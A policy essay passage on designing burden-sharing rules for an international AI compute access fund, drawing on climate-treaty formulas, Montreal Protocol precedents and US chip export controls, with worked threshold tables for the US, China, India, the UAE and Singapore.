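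### Combining compute and income

Greenhouse Development Rights, a proposal that Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict published in 2007 and revised in 2008, combines responsibility for climate change with the capacity to pay. It exempts the first $7,500 of each person's annual income, adjusted for local prices. A country's capacity is all the income above that line. Its responsibility is its emissions since 1990, leaving out those that come from consumption below the line. The index is a weighted average of the two shares:

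country's share of the burden = w × share of world responsibility + (1 − w) × share of world capacity

With equal weights, the United States would have borne about a third of the global burden in 2010 and India about 0.5%.

Because the exemption applies to each person, rich people in poor countries add to their country's share. Orria, the invented country, has 500 million people and an average income of $10,000. If everyone earned the average, its capacity would be $1.25 trillion. If a tenth of the people earned $55,000 and the rest $5,000, the average would be the same but capacity would rise to nearly $2.4 trillion. Dividing by population or GDP doesn't capture this difference.

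An AI version could measure responsibility by a country's share of world compute and capacity by its share of the UN budget. With equal weights, the United States would bear 47% of the cost and China 15%. The shares would be 72% and 10% if only compute counted, and 22% and 20% if only capacity counted. The United States would therefore want a low weight on compute and China a high one, and there is no scientific way to decide which weight is right.

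The exemption is also harder to apply to compute. People need some energy to cook and keep warm, so there is a case for ignoring the emissions from meeting basic needs. Nobody has defined an equivalent minimum of compute, and no household survey measures how much compute people use.

### Lists of named countries

Drafters can avoid formulas by listing countries. Annex I of the 1992 climate convention names the industrial countries that had to take the lead in cutting emissions. Most were former communist states in Europe or members of the OECD, a group of rich economies. Singapore, South Korea and the UAE have all become rich, but more than 30 years later they are still not on the list.

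A list is clear, and a country cannot change its position by revising its statistics. But the list is hard to update, because changes to Annex I need the consent of the country concerned, and countries that would face heavier duties have little reason to volunteer. Malta and Cyprus did ask to be added after entering the EU. Turkey, which was on the list from the start, stayed out of the convention until the other members recognised its special circumstances in 2001.

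A fixed list would go out of date much faster for AI. If negotiators had listed the main compute countries in October 2026, they might have left out the UAE because the first phase of its Stargate campus had not opened. By 2030, the UAE could have more AI power than China if the whole campus were working.

A treaty can also list countries for a technical reason instead of by wealth. In 2016, the ozone treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs, chemicals that had replaced CFCs in cooling equipment. Some alternatives to HFCs worked less well in very hot places, so ten countries got a later schedule. UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) says these countries must freeze consumption in 2028, four years after most developing countries, but must eventually cut it by 85% instead of 80%. The ten include India and the UAE, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's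 *Looking back on 2025*, even though income per person is about 18 times as high in the UAE. An AI treaty could give a named group of countries more time to register their chips if they lacked trained inspectors, whatever their compute per person.

### The same quota for every country

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 export rule that would have limited India's chip purchases, sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier had 18 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Companies there could buy chips much more freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes faced the strictest controls. Most other countries were in the middle tier, where each would have had a basic quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025–27.

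India, Singapore and the UAE were all in that tier. The same quota meant very different amounts once divided by population or GDP:

| Basic quota of 50,000 | Per 1,000 people | Per billion dollars of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8.2 | 83 |
| UAE | 4.5 | 88 |
| India | 0.03 | 12 |

To match Singapore's allowance per person, India would have needed a quota of about 12 million, almost as large as the entire American stock. Even a quota proportional to GDP would have given India about seven times as much as Singapore.

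A country could import more chips than its basic quota allowed. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the quota, and a government could double it by making a security agreement with Washington. Approved companies could also get separate allowances.

Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American companies without improving security. The European Commission objected because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, which divided the single market. In May 2025, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

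The formal replacement, effective 19 November 2026, does not use national quotas. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-linked buyers. A separate requirement covers the UAE, with an exception for deals involving only pre-approved entities. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the government chose the first five countries because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips would be diverted to places such as China, and it can add more countries later.

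Exporters anywhere also need a licence to supply a data centre if they know that it provides Chinese companies with more than a certain amount of compute. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk, and is the same whether a country has 6 million people or 1.4 billion.

The change reversed the positions of India and Singapore. Under the quota, Singapore would have had 240 times as many chips per person as India. Under the new rule, shipments to Singapore generally need a licence, while India is not among the countries named. The American government's aim had shifted from deciding how much compute each country should have to keeping chips away from Chinese companies, so trade routes and customers were more relevant than population.

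### A two-part rule for the five countries

A treaty could combine these precedents by using a threshold to decide who pays and the UN scale to decide how much. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund already works roughly like this. One possible rule for an AI access fund would read:

1. A state with fewer than 50,000 H100-equivalents operating on its territory pays nothing.
2. A state at or above that floor pays if it has at least 1,000 H100-equivalents per million residents.

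States that have to pay would divide the bill in proportion to their UN budget shares. If the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents and 8.2 billion people, 1,000 per million people is about half the world average. Since the stock grows quickly, the treaty should state both numbers as fractions of the latest world total and update them every year.

The two tests amount to one threshold for each country:

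threshold = the larger of 50,000 and 1,000 × population in millions

The absolute floor and the per-person ratio set the same threshold for a country of 50 million people. Less populous countries have to pay once they reach the floor, and more populous ones once they reach the ratio. The floor exempts small states that have only a handful of chips. Without it, Tuvalu would have to pay once it had ten H100-equivalents.

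The next table divides a $1 billion annual bill among the five countries, leaving out other states that would contribute. It counts Stargate's first phase as 1% of world compute and assumes Singapore is above the floor.

| | H100-equivalents | Threshold | Result | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.3 million | 342,000 | Pays | $511 million |
| China | 1.7 million | 1.41 million | Pays, but only just | $465 million |
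| India | 270,000 | 1.46 million | Pays nothing | 0 |
| UAE | about 170,000 | 50,000 | Pays | $13 million |
| Singapore | unknown | 50,000 | Probably pays | $11 million |

Singapore would reach the floor if AI used about 4% of its data-centre power. India is well above the floor but has less than a fifth of the compute needed to reach the per-person ratio. If India had only the chips in its public computing programme, it would also fall below the floor.

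China's stock is only 1.2 times its threshold, so if it were 20% smaller, China would pay nothing and the American bill would rise from $511 million to $954 million. Small counting errors should not change payments this much. Drafters could phase in the payment, from nothing at the threshold to the full UN share at twice the threshold. China would then pay about $150 million. The fund would still collect its $1 billion, so the United States would pay most of the difference.

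The rule should determine only which states pay. India could add more than a million H100-equivalents before owing anything, so states that pay nothing should still have to register their large clusters.

### When the bill changes but the danger does not

Under a per-person threshold, companies could reduce what governments owe by moving data centres to populous countries, without making the models any less dangerous. Suppose an American developer plans to build 11 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents. India could host all of them without exceeding its threshold, whereas Singapore would have to pay once it hosted half of one cluster.

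The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* dealt with a similar problem by defining a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, so chemicals count where people use them. An AI treaty could count a cluster towards the home country of any company that uses more than half of its capacity, and towards the host country otherwise. According to Holland & Knight, the American government uses the same threshold to decide whether a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre.

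However, this would also help some hosts. If OpenAI used most of Stargate's first phase, its chips would count towards the American total, and the UAE might drop below the floor. That result makes sense if the fund is supposed to charge the countries whose companies benefit from compute, but less so if the UAE earns large profits from the site. In either case, the UAE should have to admit inspectors.

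Neighbouring countries could also lower their bills by asking to be counted together. If Singapore had 170,000 H100-equivalents and Indonesia 50,000, Singapore would pay and Indonesia would not. But if they were counted as a single region of about 291 million people, their threshold would be 291,000 and their total 220,000, so neither would pay.

The *Montreal Protocol* lets members of a regional organisation meet their consumption limits jointly, as long as their combined consumption does not exceed the combined limit. An AI treaty could let groups of countries share payments in a similar way, but only after testing each country separately. Singapore and Indonesia could then share Singapore's bill, but they could not avoid it by counting their populations together. A group wanting to do this should also need the approval of the treaty's other members. According to UNEP, the Montreal Protocol's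 compliance committee wanted any group seeking to be treated as a regional organisation to submit a proposal to all the parties.

A company might spread 200,000 H100-equivalents across five small countries, so that each had 40,000 and none reached the floor. The November 2026 export rule addresses this by adding together "linked data centers", which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes as sites that share computing resources or workloads. A treaty could treat linked sites in different countries as one cluster and count it toward the operator's home country. Inspectors would need network records to show that the sites were linked, since the buildings could be hundreds of kilometres apart.

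Statistical changes also cause instability. The two-part rule uses population to decide who pays, but national income affects the size of the bill through the UN scale. China's share of the World Health Organization's dues was due to rise from 15% to 20% when the new scale took effect, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. A rule that also used GDP for the threshold would be even more sensitive to such changes. If the threshold were half the world average, or about 73 H100-equivalents per billion dollars, China would have to pay, since it currently has about 87. A 20% upward revision of its GDP would exempt it, as would switching to purchasing-power GDP.

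The treaty could reasonably follow the UN's method, which averages several years of income and fixes the shares for three years at a time. It should also specify market exchange rates in advance. If a government corrects its figures, the new ones should apply only from the next period, much as a correction under the ozone treaty cannot change a country's class for the year the correction covers. This would sometimes leave a country paying too much for a year or two, but it would remove most of the incentive to revise figures for advantage.

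In 1995, the ozone secretariat used UN population estimates unless a country supplied its own. An AI treaty should use UN estimates for every country, because Singapore and the UAE can each produce very different totals depending on whether they count foreign workers.

Compute changes too quickly for a three-year average. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, countries would update their registers at least every 90 days, so a rule could use the average of the four most recent updates. That way, a country could not avoid a bill by switching off its chips on the day of the count.

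Disputes over ownership could have the largest effect. China has to pay if the treaty counts compute by location, which gives it about 10% of the world total, but not if the treaty counts only the roughly 5% that Chinese companies are known to own. Adding the chips these companies rent abroad to those located in China would bring its total to about 2.1 million chips, well above its threshold.

The treaty should therefore assign every chip to exactly one country. By default this would be the host country, because inspectors can check where a chip is. A cluster would count towards the host's total until the host produced contracts and usage records showing that it should be assigned to a foreign user. ChinaTalk reports that under the American rule, regulators treat a data centre that will not answer questions about its customers as a potential violator. A treaty could treat governments similarly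 by using the secretariat's estimate for any country that fails to report, as the ozone treaty did with the UAE.
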